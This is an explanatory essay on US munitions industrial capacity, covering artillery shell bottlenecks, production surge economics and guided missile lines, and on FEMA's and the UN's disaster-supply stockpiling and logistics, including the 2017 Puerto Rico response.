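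A 155mm artillery shell starts as a steel bar. Workers heat the bar, press it into a hollow body, machine it to size and harden it. The Army has a plant for this at Scranton, Pennsylvania. A second plant melts explosive, pours it into the body and cools it slowly, because a crack or cavity in the filling could make the shell explode inside the gun. Workers there fit the remaining parts and pack the shells for shipment. Other factories make the fuze and propellant charge that gunners need for each shell.

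The final stages of shell production can take a long time to set up even when money is available. A new plant at Camden, Arkansas, fills, assembles and packs shells under a $44.9 million contract. Urbaniak (2025), in *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, reports that construction began in April 2023 and that the plant opened two years later. The contractor had never done this work on this type of shell, so the Army sent it the technical documents and reviewed its progress on site. The plant is meant to reach a full rate of 50,000 shells a month, but it can fill only as many shell bodies as the forges send it.

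The slowest step sets the output of the whole chain. Suppose a country can forge 60,000 shell bodies a month, machine 40,000, fill 50,000 and make 25,000 fuzes. It gets 25,000 usable rounds a month. A second filling plant would add none, and doubling fuze production would add only 15,000, because machining would then be the limit.

During the Korean War the Army's filling plants could always have met their schedules, but deliveries slipped because parts arrived late. Metal parts were the main constraint. Planners who looked at maximum production for the 1991 Gulf War found that fuzes limited output of most types of mortar round. By 2002 the Army had only one source for 71 of 302 critical components.

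Leftover parts can hide a bottleneck for a while. During the Korean War, manufacturers used up metal parts left over from 1945. During the Gulf War, some plants completed a year's production in six months, then had to wait another six months to a year for the slowest-arriving supplies before they could start again.

Unused floor space is a poor measure of how much more a country could make. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, found in the mid-2000s that most US munitions plants were running at a fraction of their capacity, but that most could not increase output quickly because they had to wait for components. The only American maker of the metal links that join cartridges into belts had nearly gone bankrupt a few years earlier. The company running the Lake City ammunition plant bought the link maker and moved its production into the plant.

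A plant that has all the parts it needs can usually raise output fastest by adding a second or third shift. Once it runs three shifts, it needs more machines to expand further, and advanced machine tools can take years to arrive, according to CSIS's *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy*. A new explosives plant must also be built well away from towns. Waste disposal can limit output too. In 2020 the Army budgeted $16.4 million to expand the landfill at Holston, the Tennessee plant that makes its explosives, because it would be full in 2022.

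### Government plants and private promises

The government owns many of these plants because private firms have little reason to. In 1955 the Army's Ordnance Department, then in charge of ammunition, argued that a private owner would need to earn a return on the plant in peacetime and so would convert it to civilian goods. Converting it back in a war, the department said, would cost more than the government had gained by selling it. The Army therefore owns the plants that make explosives and fill shells, and hires companies to run them. GAO notes that this preserves capacity that industry is unwilling to maintain because demand has swung so widely.

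The research organisation RAND studied the plants from 1999 to 2002 and concluded that none of the usual grounds for government ownership applied to ammunition. Its analysis favoured selling the plants but warned that this could reduce capacity. The Army did not accept the proposal. CSIS criticises the length of the operating contracts, which last only five to ten years, so a company may not stay long enough to profit from a new machine.

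The Army also tried something close to the airlines' call-up commitment. By January 1965 it had placed 240 sets of its own production equipment with about 180 private firms, which had agreed to switch to ammunition in an emergency. The agreements applied only if the government declared a mobilisation, and President Johnson decided not to declare one for Vietnam. Most of the firms preferred their civilian business. Only 26 of the 224 private producers at work in 1968 had been holding the Army's idle equipment. The government had to buy new machines for other companies or ship them the unused ones.

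### Laying equipment away

When a line stops, the government can preserve its equipment, a practice the Army calls layaway. Crews clean and store the machines, and engineers record the designs and process data that a future workforce would need. The U.S. Army budget document *Industrial Facilities* (2020) gives the cost of layaway for three years, but its 2021 figures are requests.

| Fiscal year | Layaway | Upkeep of inactive facilities | Total |
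|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $18.0 million | $1.8 million | $19.8 million |
| 2020 | $11.5 million | $6.5 million | $18.0 million |
| 2021 | $10.1 million | $5.2 million | $15.3 million |

Some of this money pays for decontaminating and demolishing buildings the Army no longer wants, so keeping equipment ready costs even less. The Army is investing $635 million in one new artillery ammunition plant, according to the U.S. Army's *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*. That amount would cover about 35 years of layaway and upkeep at the 2020 level.

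Layaway is cheap because it preserves only the tooling. Around 2001 the Army estimated that reopening laid-away plants would take 7 to 13 months. Restarting TNT production would take 18 months and cost $28 million. Experience from the Korean War suggests that such estimates should be treated as minimums.

More recent costs are harder to find. HigherGov's *Industrial Facilities* lists the budget line at $1.08 billion in the 2026 request but does not separate layaway from new construction. The Army doesn't appear to publish the cost of running an active plant below capacity. None of the three programmes in the 2020 budget document covers that cost, which is presumably included in the price of the ammunition.

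### Steady orders at a low rate

The most reliable way to keep a munitions line warm is to keep it producing. The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest output at which a line keeps its workers, suppliers and qualifications. It is well below the most efficient rate, so each unit costs more because the plant's fixed costs are spread over fewer units. *10 USC 2431* required the Defense Department to report both rates for its weapons, and defined the most efficient rate as the most a plant could make with a single eight-hour shift a day.

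Let F be a plant's fixed cost per year, v the cost of materials and labour for each shell, and q the number of shells it makes in a year. Each shell then costs

v + F/q.

A hypothetical plant can make 100,000 shells a month, with fixed costs of $150 million a year and $2,000 of materials and labour in each shell. A shell costs $2,125 at full rate and about $2,890 when the plant makes only 14,000 a month. At the lower rate, the government pays roughly $129 million a year more than it would for the same shells at the full-rate price, and this is the cost of holding the unused capacity.

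Firms also need to know how long the orders will last. The Defense Department is often the only customer, so a company that expands for a surge that never comes cannot easily sell the capacity to anyone else. Until mid-1967, each US budget for Vietnam assumed that the fighting would last another six months, and commercial manufacturers would not convert their factories for six months of barely profitable work. A multiyear contract reduces that risk, but Congress has to approve it, and it commits money that the military might later want for newer weapons.

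The government can preserve some production knowledge with much smaller orders. Under a 1938 law, the Army placed "educational orders" for small quantities of difficult items so that ordinary manufacturers could learn to make them and buy the tools. About 82 companies took part, and by April 1941 more than half had production orders. An order for a few dozen shells will not keep a supplier in business, but it lets engineers find problems in the production process.

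### Renting out the empty space

Since the early 1990s the Army has also leased unused parts of its plants to commercial tenants, whose rent helps pay for roofs, roads and guards. Congress gave the program between $2.5 million and $4.1 million a year from 2014 to 2025, according to HigherGov's *ARMS Initiative*. The money pays for marketing and for renovating buildings for tenants.

Joint Munitions Command reported in 2009 that the leases had saved the government $407 million for $274 million spent on investments and incentives. By the Army's own accounting, the net gain of $133 million averages about $8 million a year since the programme began. At three sites the tenants' payments had reduced the Army's maintenance bill to zero. Tenants such as warehouse companies help keep the buildings in repair but do not train workers to pour explosive, so leasing works best as a supplement to orders.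 The Army would also have to move tenants out if it needed the space in a war.

### Trading stock against speed

A store of shells and a warm production line can partly replace each other, because the store only has to last until production catches up. Let D be the number of shells an army needs each month, P the number its factories make in peacetime, and T the number of months that output takes to rise evenly from P to D. At the start the army is short by D − P shells a month. The gap closes steadily, so on average it is half that size, and the stock required is

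T(D − P)/2.

Suppose an army needs 100,000 shells a month and peacetime output is 14,000. If output rises steadily to meet that need over 36 months, the army needs a stock of 1.55 million shells to cover the shortfall. If the rise takes 12 months, it needs 516,000.

The formula makes four optimistic assumptions: the need is constant, output starts rising on the first day, every stored shell works, and the army can accept an empty store at the end. If output first stays flat for six months, the army needs another 516,000 shells, as many as it needs for the whole 12-month climb. In 2002 the general in charge of the US ammunition stockpile reported that 24% of it was unserviceable. At that rate, an army would have to store about 680,000 shells to have 516,000 it could fire.

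US planners in the 1960s set their reserves on the same principle, assuming production would catch up within six months. But their own mobilisation plans allowed 11 to 14 months for inactive plants to reach full production and more than two years for producers to meet the total need. In January 1965 the plants were making 7% of what a war would require. By September 1966 eight types of ammunition essential to combat had almost run out. The Army cancelled no major operations, but it rationed shells, used fewer flares at night and relied more on aircraft.

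The Besson Board, an official review of Vietnam logistics, concluded that a warm base with a small stock was cheaper and left the country better prepared than a large stock with a less ready base. The costs can be close, as they are for the hypothetical plant. Cutting its ramp-up from 36 months to 12 removes the need to store 1.03 million shells, worth $2.2 billion at $2,125 each. Interest on that sum at 4% comes to $88 million a year, and storage, inspection and replacement at 2% would add $44 million. Holding the shells would therefore cost $132 million a year, against $129 million for the unused capacity.

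The length of the war may matter more than that small difference. In 1991 the United States fought Iraq almost entirely from stock. Only ten types of ammunition were in short supply at the start, and the war ended before new production could contribute much. Stocks also go out of date. American troops in Korea had millions of tons of ammunition left from the Second World War, but some of the anti-tank rockets bounced off Soviet-built tanks.

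A small stock leaves little room for error in estimating how quickly factories can increase production. If the army stored enough shells for a 12-month increase, 516,000, and the increase took 22 months, the stock would run out in the eighth month, when the factories were making about 42,000 of the 100,000 shells the army needed a month.

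## How fast munitions output rose after 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 155mm shells a month. Ukrainian gunners were firing about 8,000 a day (White 2026, *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million*), so a month's American output would have lasted them less than two days. The United States sent Ukraine more than 3 million shells, and the Army set out to raise production to 100,000 a month. The stock calculation for a warm base allowed up to 36 months for this increase, but after 49 months the Army had completed about a quarter of it.

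### Shell output against its targets

Officials grew more optimistic about shell production during 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the Army first aimed for 85,000 shells a month by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Boost 155mm Ammo Production To 85,000 Rounds Per Month*. Later that year the Pentagon's acquisition chief said the department was on track for 100,000 by 2025, as Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* reported. In 2024 officials expected to reach 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of the year, according to Shephard's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. In May 2024 the Army secretary was "confident" of reaching 100,000 by the end of the year, according to Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*.

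| Date | Shells a month | Official target at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | none |
| 2023 | 28,000 | 85,000 by 2028, then 100,000 by 2025 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000, with no firm date |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Minadeo (2025), *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*. The last figure comes from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (July 2026). The auditors found that the Army had missed its formal deadline of October 2025 by a wide margin.

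The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). At 36,000 shells a month, the factories would need about seven years to replace the 3 million shells sent to Ukraine, even if American troops fired none in the meantime. At 100,000 a month, they would need two and a half years.

### Too few shell bodies

The audit identified the metal shell body as "the limiting factor", according to Army Times (2026). Four plants should by now be making slightly more than 100,000 bodies a month together. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives their output in March 2026.

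| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The new plant at Mesquite accounts for 30,000 of the 55,000 missing shell bodies. Scranton accounts for another 20,000 because of problems upgrading its equipment, so the Army would have fallen well short even if Mesquite had worked.

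The plants made enough bodies for 46,000 shells a month, but the auditors counted only 36,000 finished rounds. The second figure equals the combined output of the two Pennsylvania plants, so the count may leave out shells with Canadian bodies. If it does, production probably rose after July 2025 instead of falling. Otherwise, some later step was holding up 10,000 shells a month.

Mesquite's failure began with an attempt to save time. In November 2022 the Army gave the work to General Dynamics without a competition, partly because the company had 20 years' experience of making shell bodies at Scranton. To avoid waiting for new machines, General Dynamics adapted available equipment designed for the M107, an older shell slightly shorter and lighter than the current M795. According to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), Army officials told the auditors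 they had seen the plan as a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity".

The company missed its first milestones within seven months. The plant, which cost the Army $469 million, opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made a single body that met the specification. The Army halted work there in August 2025 and let the order lapse only at the end of April 2026.

General Dynamics is now replacing the machines, reportedly with $200 million of its own money. Under the revised plan, Mesquite will make 20,000 bodies a month and other manufacturers will make 9,000 by December 2028. The other three plants should make 71,000 at full rate, which would bring the total to 100,000 more than three years after the deadline. Even that may be optimistic, because the auditors said the Army had not explained how Mesquite would start producing, and the Army's acquisition chief expects the plant to supply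 mainly foreign buyers. The original target of 85,000 a month by 2028 now looks like the realistic one.

Capacity to fill shells is growing much faster. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 a month by December 2027, helped by new plants in Arkansas and Kansas. In July 2026, eleven months after announcing the contract, it also broke ground on a $635 million plant in Iowa that will replace a line from the Second World War. The plant's designers want it to run at both wartime rates and the minimum sustaining rate, according to *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa* (Chambers, 2026). If they succeed, it should be easier for the Army to keep the line warm after the current demand ends.

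It is also unclear whether 100,000 is the right number. GAO's *DOD Munitions* found in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production to what the forces need, and that its total requirement had not driven the increase in shell output. Officials said that without such a plan the services can end up reacting to events.

### Four missiles compared

Guided missiles offer better evidence of why some production lines sped up and others did not. In September 2024 the Pentagon published a list of weapons whose output had risen and reported that it had invested $5.3 billion in production. The list left out weapons whose output had stalled, so it could not show whether the money had caused the increases.

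In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, Loidolt (2025) of the National Defense University, a college run by the US military, set out to include both kinds. The study compares four guided weapons that the United States gave Ukraine before 2024 and that officials or manufacturers wanted to produce faster. The Army manages all four, which removes one possible source of difference. Loidolt acknowledges that they are neither a random sample nor perfectly comparable.

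| Weapon | First in service | Orders before the invasion | Output, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger, anti-aircraft missile | 1981 | no US purchase for 18 years | no missiles from the 2022 order |
| Javelin, anti-tank missile | 1996 | about the minimum sustaining rate | up 14% |
| GMLRS, guided artillery rocket | 2005 | more than 26,000 in 2017–2021 | up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE, Patriot interceptor | 2015 | more than 1,000 in 2015–2021 | up more than 100% |

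All four received emergency money and new contracts soon after the invasion. Loidolt concludes that earlier orders, and the investment that came with them, explain the differences better than anything the Pentagon did during the crisis.

The study's main data series track the rates factories could achieve, and Loidolt notes that delivery can be a separate bottleneck. A 40% increase therefore doesn't mean that 40% more rockets reached the Army.

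### Stinger, the cold line

The United States has sent Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers, which soldiers fire from the shoulder at low-flying aircraft. The Army had let production lapse because its stocks were full, it was extending the life of its old missiles, and it was working on a modern replacement.

The Stinger programme had stopped and started seven times to fill foreign orders. But the foreign customer often supplied the rare, dated components itself, so these short runs did little to keep the normal suppliers in business. An official could have seen a recently built Stinger and overestimated the country's ability to make more.

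The Pentagon moved quickly on contracts after receiving emergency funds on 1 May 2022. It placed an order within 20 days and had awarded the manufacturer $624 million by the end of the month. At that stage, production looked likely to resume in 2023.

The engineers then had to redesign the seeker, the part in the missile's nose that finds the target, because some of its components were no longer sold. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. Rocket motors were scarce too. The Pentagon and the manufacturer came to expect the first missiles in mid-2026 at the earliest, four years after the order. The 20 days of contracting were little more than 1% of that wait, so faster paperwork could hardly have shortened it.

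### Guided rockets, the warm line

GMLRS rockets can hit targets about 70 kilometres away, and Ukraine began using them against Russian supply depots and launch sites in the summer of 2022. Loidolt puts 2024 output at 14,000 a month. This must be a mistake for 14,000 a year, because the Army and its foreign partners had bought only about 26,000 in the five years before the invasion. If so, output rose from about 10,000 a year to 14,000.

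The earlier orders had exposed problems while there was still time to fix them. Managers bought a lifetime supply of a guidance chip that was going out of production. By 2021 the manufacturer was building up a second supplier of rocket motors, and the Army had listed ageing parts in the fuze, guidance set and motor that would need replacing.

Even so, a shortage of motors held back production after 2022, and the manufacturer looked for yet another supplier. At the end of 2023 the Army still had to restart production of the containers that hold the rockets and update the guidance set. The warm line had many of the same problems as the cold one, but its managers had started fixing them earlier and could keep delivering rockets in the meantime.

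### Do earlier orders really explain the difference?

Complexity can't explain why output of some weapons grew more than others. The Patriot interceptor is the most advanced of the four, and its output grew the most, while output of the simpler Javelin hardly grew. If the slower-growing weapons had simply been harder to make, the comparison would be weak evidence about the value of earlier orders.

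The weapons' age is a more serious rival explanation. Across the four weapons, the later one entered service, the more its output grew. Old designs contain parts that nobody makes any more, and regular orders would not have persuaded every chip maker to keep making parts for a missile from 1981. The two explanations overlap, since a steady buyer has reason to redesign old parts before they run out, and four cases are too few to separate them.

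Emergency funding also differed. Loidolt reports $755 million of Ukraine-related investment in the Patriot interceptor and $78 million to expand Javelin production, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Javelin also received very large orders, including a three-year contract in 2023 worth up to $7 billion. Its maximum production rate nevertheless fell after the invasion, as its motor supplier struggled and skilled workers and test equipment ran short. Javelin may have had bad luck with one supplier, but its experience also suggests that a line running at its minimum sustaining rate can be unable to speed up quickly.

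The timing supports Loidolt's argument better than the ranking does. Before the invasion, the Patriot manufacturer planned to make 500 interceptors a year. It began expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022, and output later reached 550 a year. The money Congress approved in 2022 therefore did not start the expansion, though it may have helped the factory reach full production sooner.

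The study also covers only about the first two years of emergency spending. Missiles of this kind take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, so money spent in 2022 had little chance of producing results by 2024. Loidolt (2026), in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, accepts that the full results are still to come. But the first two years may be the ones that matter for a reserve. A 1982 Pentagon exercise found that a six-month surge would increase production only negligibly.

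Artillery shells, which the study does not examine, count against a strong version of its conclusion. The Army doubled shell output by the end of 2023, and the auditors attributed part of the overall rise to expansion and modernisation at existing plants, partly funded by the emergency money. The same emergency spending produced nothing at Mesquite, where the company had to make an untried process work. Crisis spending seems to raise output fastest where people are already making the product, which fits Loidolt's argument, but the increase there can be large.

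### The agreements of 2026

The United States used more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles during a 39-day air campaign in the war with Iran. That was more than five years' production at the recent rate of under 200 a year. It also fired many interceptors from its Patriot and THAAD air defence systems.

The Pentagon began signing long-term "framework agreements" with the main manufacturers, Lockheed Martin and RTX, in January (JINSA, 2026), before the war started. The large contracts came afterwards. In June the Pentagon awarded Lockheed up to $35 billion over seven years for THAAD interceptors, and by the end of July Lockheed's contract for Patriot interceptors was worth up to $58.6 billion. A $22.9 billion contract for Tomahawks followed in August. The table compares planned capacity with recent output and lists the dates Park gives in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* for the first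 deliveries from the 2027 budget.

| Weapon | Recent output per year | Planned capacity per year | First delivery from 2027 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | 600 to 650 | 2,000 by 2030 | May 2029 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | mid-2029 |
| Tomahawk | under 200 | more than 1,000 | March 2030 |

A capacity of 2,000 means a factory could make 2,000 interceptors a year if it had the orders, workers and parts. If Patriot capacity rises evenly from 600 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030 and Lockheed uses all of it, the company would make 5,900 interceptors from 2027 through 2030. About half of current production goes to other countries. If that continued, the United States would receive about 2,950 over those four years, fewer than the 3,203 the Pentagon requested for 2027 alone.

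The Army asked for 857 THAAD interceptors in the 2027 budget. Making them would take nine years at the present rate and just over two at the planned rate.

Part of the money was also uncertain. A framework agreement sets out what the Pentagon intends to buy, but Congress still has to approve the funding. CSIS pointed out in August that 92% of the Patriot interceptors in the 2027 request depended on a separate spending bill that might not pass. The companies were investing anyway. Lockheed had committed more than $9 billion to expansion, and second-quarter capital spending by the publicly listed companies with agreements was 31% higher than a year earlier, although some of that spending went to their civilian businesses.

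Once Congress provides the money, officials need several months to sign a contract, and the factory then takes years to deliver. For JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, Park expects the contract for the 2027 order six months into the budget year, the first missile 36 months later and the last one 11 months after that, or 53 months after the budget year begins.

JASSM stocks will nevertheless recover much sooner than the others. American forces fired more than 1,100 of them at Iran, but the Air Force had bought nearly 500 a year for a decade, and the JASSM factory already seems to be running at its maximum rate. Within several months to a year, missiles from those earlier orders should replace the ones fired. Tomahawk stocks will not recover until late 2030, because the Pentagon had ordered an average of only 86 a year. Regular orders helped JASSM stocks mainly by keeping many missiles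 in production, so the factory did not have to speed up.

In April Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told lawmakers that the companies would need one to two years to scale up under the new agreements and that this "won't be soon enough", according to Fox News.

The Pentagon is also ordering simpler weapons that factories can make quickly from the start. In May 2026 it signed agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles by the beginning of 2030. One of the manufacturers, Anduril, is due to deliver its first 1,000 in 2027, whereas the first missile from a new Tomahawk order takes 34 months. According to CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, Anduril has also opened a rocket motor factory in Mississippi and expects to reach a rate of 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. A new supplier could relieve the shortage that slowed all four weapons in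 Loidolt's study, but the Pentagon would be relying on an untried production line, as the Army did at Mesquite.

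## Disaster supplies stored near where they will be needed

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the US government's response to disasters, keeps water, meals, cots, tarps and generators ready for people who have lost their homes, power or water supply. These goods are already made, so most of the delay comes from moving them.

FEMA's two largest warehouses are in Fort Worth, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. A smaller one, the Caribbean Distribution Center in Puerto Rico, serves that island and the US Virgin Islands. FEMA also moves goods to staging areas near where it expects a storm to strike. In its review of the 2017 hurricanes, FEMA (2018) credits stocks in and near Texas and Florida for quick deliveries there after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Most main roads in both states reopened within days, so trucks could bring more supplies.

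FEMA also signs contracts that settle terms before a disaster so that it can order at once, much as the military can with the airlines. A 2006 law passed after Hurricane Katrina requires these advance contracts. Just before Hurricane Harvey struck in August 2017, FEMA had 59 of them, including 15 for goods such as water and tarps and 44 for services such as ambulances and housing inspections.

### The route of a pallet of water

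Under FEMA's plan for Puerto Rico, a municipality first reports what it needs, such as water. FEMA staff then enter an order in a tracking system. One office approves the order, another finds the water, and a third books the transport. Workers load the pallet of water into a shipping container, fasten a numbered seal to the door and attach a GPS transponder.

The container goes by road to the port of Jacksonville, Florida. A barge to the Caribbean takes six or seven days, plus time for loading and unloading. From the port of San Juan, a truck takes the container to one of two federal staging areas. Another truck then takes the water to a regional staging area or distribution point run by Puerto Rico's government. FEMA's responsibility ends when someone there signs for the water.

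Water that arrives at a regional area still has to reach households. In 2017 Puerto Rico's National Guard and State Guard passed supplies from the regional areas to the island's 78 municipalities, which organised distribution with help from charities. FEMA's tracking system was not designed to track water all the way to households, so its records cannot be used to work out how long households waited for their first delivery.

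### One central store or several local ones

A central store can serve whichever place a storm hits, so it needs less stock than separate local stores would. Suppose each of five islands has a 10% chance of a severe hurricane in any year and would need a million litres of water afterwards. Stocking every island for its own hurricane takes 5 million litres. If the storms strike independently, a central store of 2 million litres would be enough in 99% of years.

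However, storms do not strike neighbouring islands independently. If a hurricane always hit all five together, the central store would also need 5 million litres, and its water would still arrive later. A shared store saves the most when the places using it rarely need it at the same time.

A local store arrives sooner but may be on the wrong island, and the storm may damage the warehouse or block the roads around it. One compromise is to keep enough locally to last until the central stock arrives. If people need u litres a day and a shipment takes L days, the local store has to hold

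u × L.

Puerto Rico had 3.7 million residents in 2017. At 3 litres of water per person per day, they would have needed 111 million litres for ten days, more than FEMA shipped there in the seven months after the hurricanes. Storing that much is hardly realistic. If only a tenth of the residents lacked other water, 11 million litres would be enough, so a planner needs a good estimate of how many people will have no other supply.

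### Two hurricanes in two weeks

Hurricane Irma passed just north of the Virgin Islands and Puerto Rico on 6 September 2017. FEMA used its Puerto Rico warehouse as intended, sending containers from it to St. Thomas in the Virgin Islands. By 15 September, FEMA had removed 90% of the warehouse's bottled water, 61% of its meals and all its tarps and cots, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FEMA Emptied Its Puerto Rico Warehouse Just Before Maria Struck*. Route Fifty's *FEMA Acknowledges Shortcomings In Puerto Rico Hurricane Response* (2018) reported that the warehouse had 180 units of roof sheeting left, or 1% of the total.

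Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September, before FEMA had refilled the warehouse. The storm closed the ports and airports and cut power to the whole island. The first barge reached San Juan on 23 September with 6,000 cots, 31 generators and 924,000 litres of water, a quarter of a litre per resident. The first supply aircraft landed the same day, and a ship from the Maritime Administration, which also runs the Ready Reserve Force, brought 1.1 million meals to St. Thomas the next day.

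FEMA disputes that it was unprepared. Its *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report Full Story* maintains that the agency had sent extra goods to the Caribbean, kept supplies offshore while Maria passed, and never ran out. That may be true of the operation as a whole, but a family without a roof could not use a tarp that was still on the mainland. The two weeks between Irma and Maria gave FEMA time for one barge trip at most, and the responses to Harvey and Irma had already used up many of the goods it would have sent.

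### Where the shipments waited

DHS OIG's *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (2020), an audit by the inspector general of FEMA's parent department, examined shipments of food, water, blankets, cots, tarps and sheeting up to April 2018. According to FEMA's tracking system, shipments that reached sites run by Puerto Rico's government took an average of 69 days to arrive. FEMA could not produce supporting documents for 86 of the 90 shipments the auditors sampled, so the delivery figures come largely from FEMA's own entries in that system.

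| Stage | Average days |
|---|---|
| From the mainland to Puerto Rico | 13 |
| In FEMA's custody on the island | 48 |
| Final transfer to a regional staging area or distribution point | 7.5 |

About four-fifths of the delivery time passed after the goods had reached Puerto Rico. FEMA shipped 97 million litres of water and 53 million meals, of which 36 million litres and 24 million meals reached the government's sites.

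The 69-day average overstates how long people waited in the worst weeks because it includes goods that arrived months after Maria, when a container could sit in a yard without leaving people short of water. By the end of November, 92% of customers had running water again. The average also leaves out thousands of shipments whose destination FEMA could not identify.

In a survey, the municipalities reported that their first food and water arrived after about 10 days on average, and only 8 of 30 received enough water in that delivery. In the third and fourth weeks, 81% usually got what they asked for within three days, and by the end of the fourth week 76% had enough food. Only 38% of the municipalities responded, and they did so a year or more after the storm, so the exact figures are uncertain.

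The auditors also found that FEMA had lost track of 4,462 shipments, or 38% of those they examined, containing goods worth an estimated $257 million. FEMA searched more than 3,000 containers around the island and eventually accounted for all but 19 of the 9,775 it had shipped. Some were empty or held something other than what the records listed, and DHS OIG concluded that nobody could work out how much of the contents had disappeared.

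Losing track of supplies can still delay them, because a manager cannot send water to a town without knowing which container holds it. FEMA had GPS data for only 3.4% of shipments within Puerto Rico. Some transponders did not work, and stacked containers blocked the signals of others. In Jacksonville the shipping contractor, Crowley, broke the seals and repacked goods to save space, then listed the contents only as "relief supplies". The auditors blamed FEMA's oversight for this and made no finding about Crowley's responsibility. Their analysis suggested that about 1,000 containers might never have left Jacksonville.

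### Missing stock and missing trucks

Tarps are the clearest example of storing too little nearby. The warehouse had none when Maria struck, and municipalities waited an average of 22 days for their first delivery. The first generators took 31 days to reach the municipalities, and the share of municipalities with enough generators never exceeded a third.

For water, local distribution seems to have been the larger problem after the first days. A full warehouse on the island would have avoided the 13-day journey from the mainland, but delivering the water would still have required trucks, drivers and passable roads. FEMA could not hire enough drivers, partly because the local contractors were disaster survivors themselves, and debris blocked roads across the island. Officials also struggled to learn who needed what because 95% of cell towers were out of service. A week after the storm, they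 had no information on 37 of the 69 hospitals.

In its plans, FEMA assumed that Puerto Rico's government would take over at the regional staging areas, as the National Guard had done in Texas after Harvey. But Puerto Rico was much less prepared, and a 2011 exercise had already indicated that it would need extensive federal help to move goods to distribution points. FEMA ended up leasing trucks with drivers and delivering to some towns itself. It also airdropped supplies to isolated communities as early as three days after landfall, but the auditors judged the quantities too small.

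FEMA was also short of staff. Nearly 30% of its workforce was already working on smaller disasters when the hurricane season began, and by the time Maria struck, 81% of the people trained on its tracking system were working on the responses in Texas or Florida. More than 4,000 employees of other federal agencies helped during the season. They could do work that needed little training, but FEMA did not always match those with specialist skills to jobs that required them.

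### When the advance contracts ran out

Hurricanes Harvey and Irma used up FEMA's stock and its advance contracts for meals, tarps and water. The meal suppliers were at capacity and could not make more for Puerto Rico. FEMA sent boxes of snacks instead, some containing biscuits and sweets, and Puerto Rican officials counted about 12 boxes as one meal. A contract for goods not yet made depends on spare production capacity, and three large storms in a month drew on the same factories.

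FEMA therefore had to find new suppliers during the emergency. From late August to the end of November, it committed more than $3 billion to contracts for the three hurricanes, compared with about $1.3 billion for all its contracts in a normal year. It put priority ratings on 515 contracts and orders, compared with one contract for Katrina. These ratings legally required suppliers to serve the government first.

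Two of the new contracts, for tarps and plastic sheeting, went to Bronze Star, which failed to deliver. FEMA cancelled them within a month. FEMA said in its own review that the season's three contract cancellations did not hinder its work, but Sklar (2021), testifying for the inspector general's office, said Bronze Star's failure had delayed crucial supplies and made it harder for residents to protect their homes. The 22-day wait for tarps supports Sklar's account, although it does not show how much of the delay Bronze Star caused.

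An advance contract can also leave out work that turns out to be needed. In August 2016 FEMA hired Crowley to store goods for the Virgin Islands, with a spending limit of $4 million. The contract did not include trucking to the port, handling at either end or delivery to the staging areas. After the hurricanes FEMA verbally asked Crowley to do all of this, and in March 2018 the company billed it $159 million. FEMA initially accepted about $114 million of that as reasonable, and the dispute over the rest went to court.

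FEMA has since replaced that agreement with one that covers the whole journey from the mainland. It also raised its stock targets for the islands and ordered 300 more generators. The extra stock should help most in the first days of a disaster, but delivering it will still require drivers and passable roads.

### The UN's shared depots

The United Nations Humanitarian Response Depots (UNHRD) store relief goods for many organisations. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, runs them in Ghana, Italy, Malaysia, Panama and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025, 57 organisations kept stock in the depots, which sent goods to 93 countries and territories.

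The UN Humanitarian Response Depot (UNHRD) provides storage and routine handling for free, while users pay the full cost of buying and transporting goods, according to UNHRD's *Our Services*. Host governments provide the sites, and donors help fund the network. An aid agency still has money tied up in the goods it stores. Agencies could be tempted to leave unneeded goods there because storage is free, and the network has set limits on its stocks of 44 common items.

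Agencies can also borrow from one another. An agency that stores tents in Dubai but needs them in Honduras can use another agency's tents in Panama and repay the loan later, in cash or in kind. A small charity can therefore get some of the benefits of storing supplies in several regions without buying a separate stock for each. The tents must be interchangeable, which is one reason the depots standardise specifications and stock unbranded items.

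CARE's *UNHRD*, a guide from an aid charity that uses the depots, says they can deliver anywhere in the world within 24 to 48 hours. The network's own target is looser, at 55% of outbound deliveries within 72 hours. UNHRD's *2025 in review* reports that it completed 81% within that time, compared with an earlier baseline of 44%. The word "outbound" suggests that the measured time ends well before a family receives a tent, so this figure is not comparable with the 10 days that Puerto Rico's municipalities waited.

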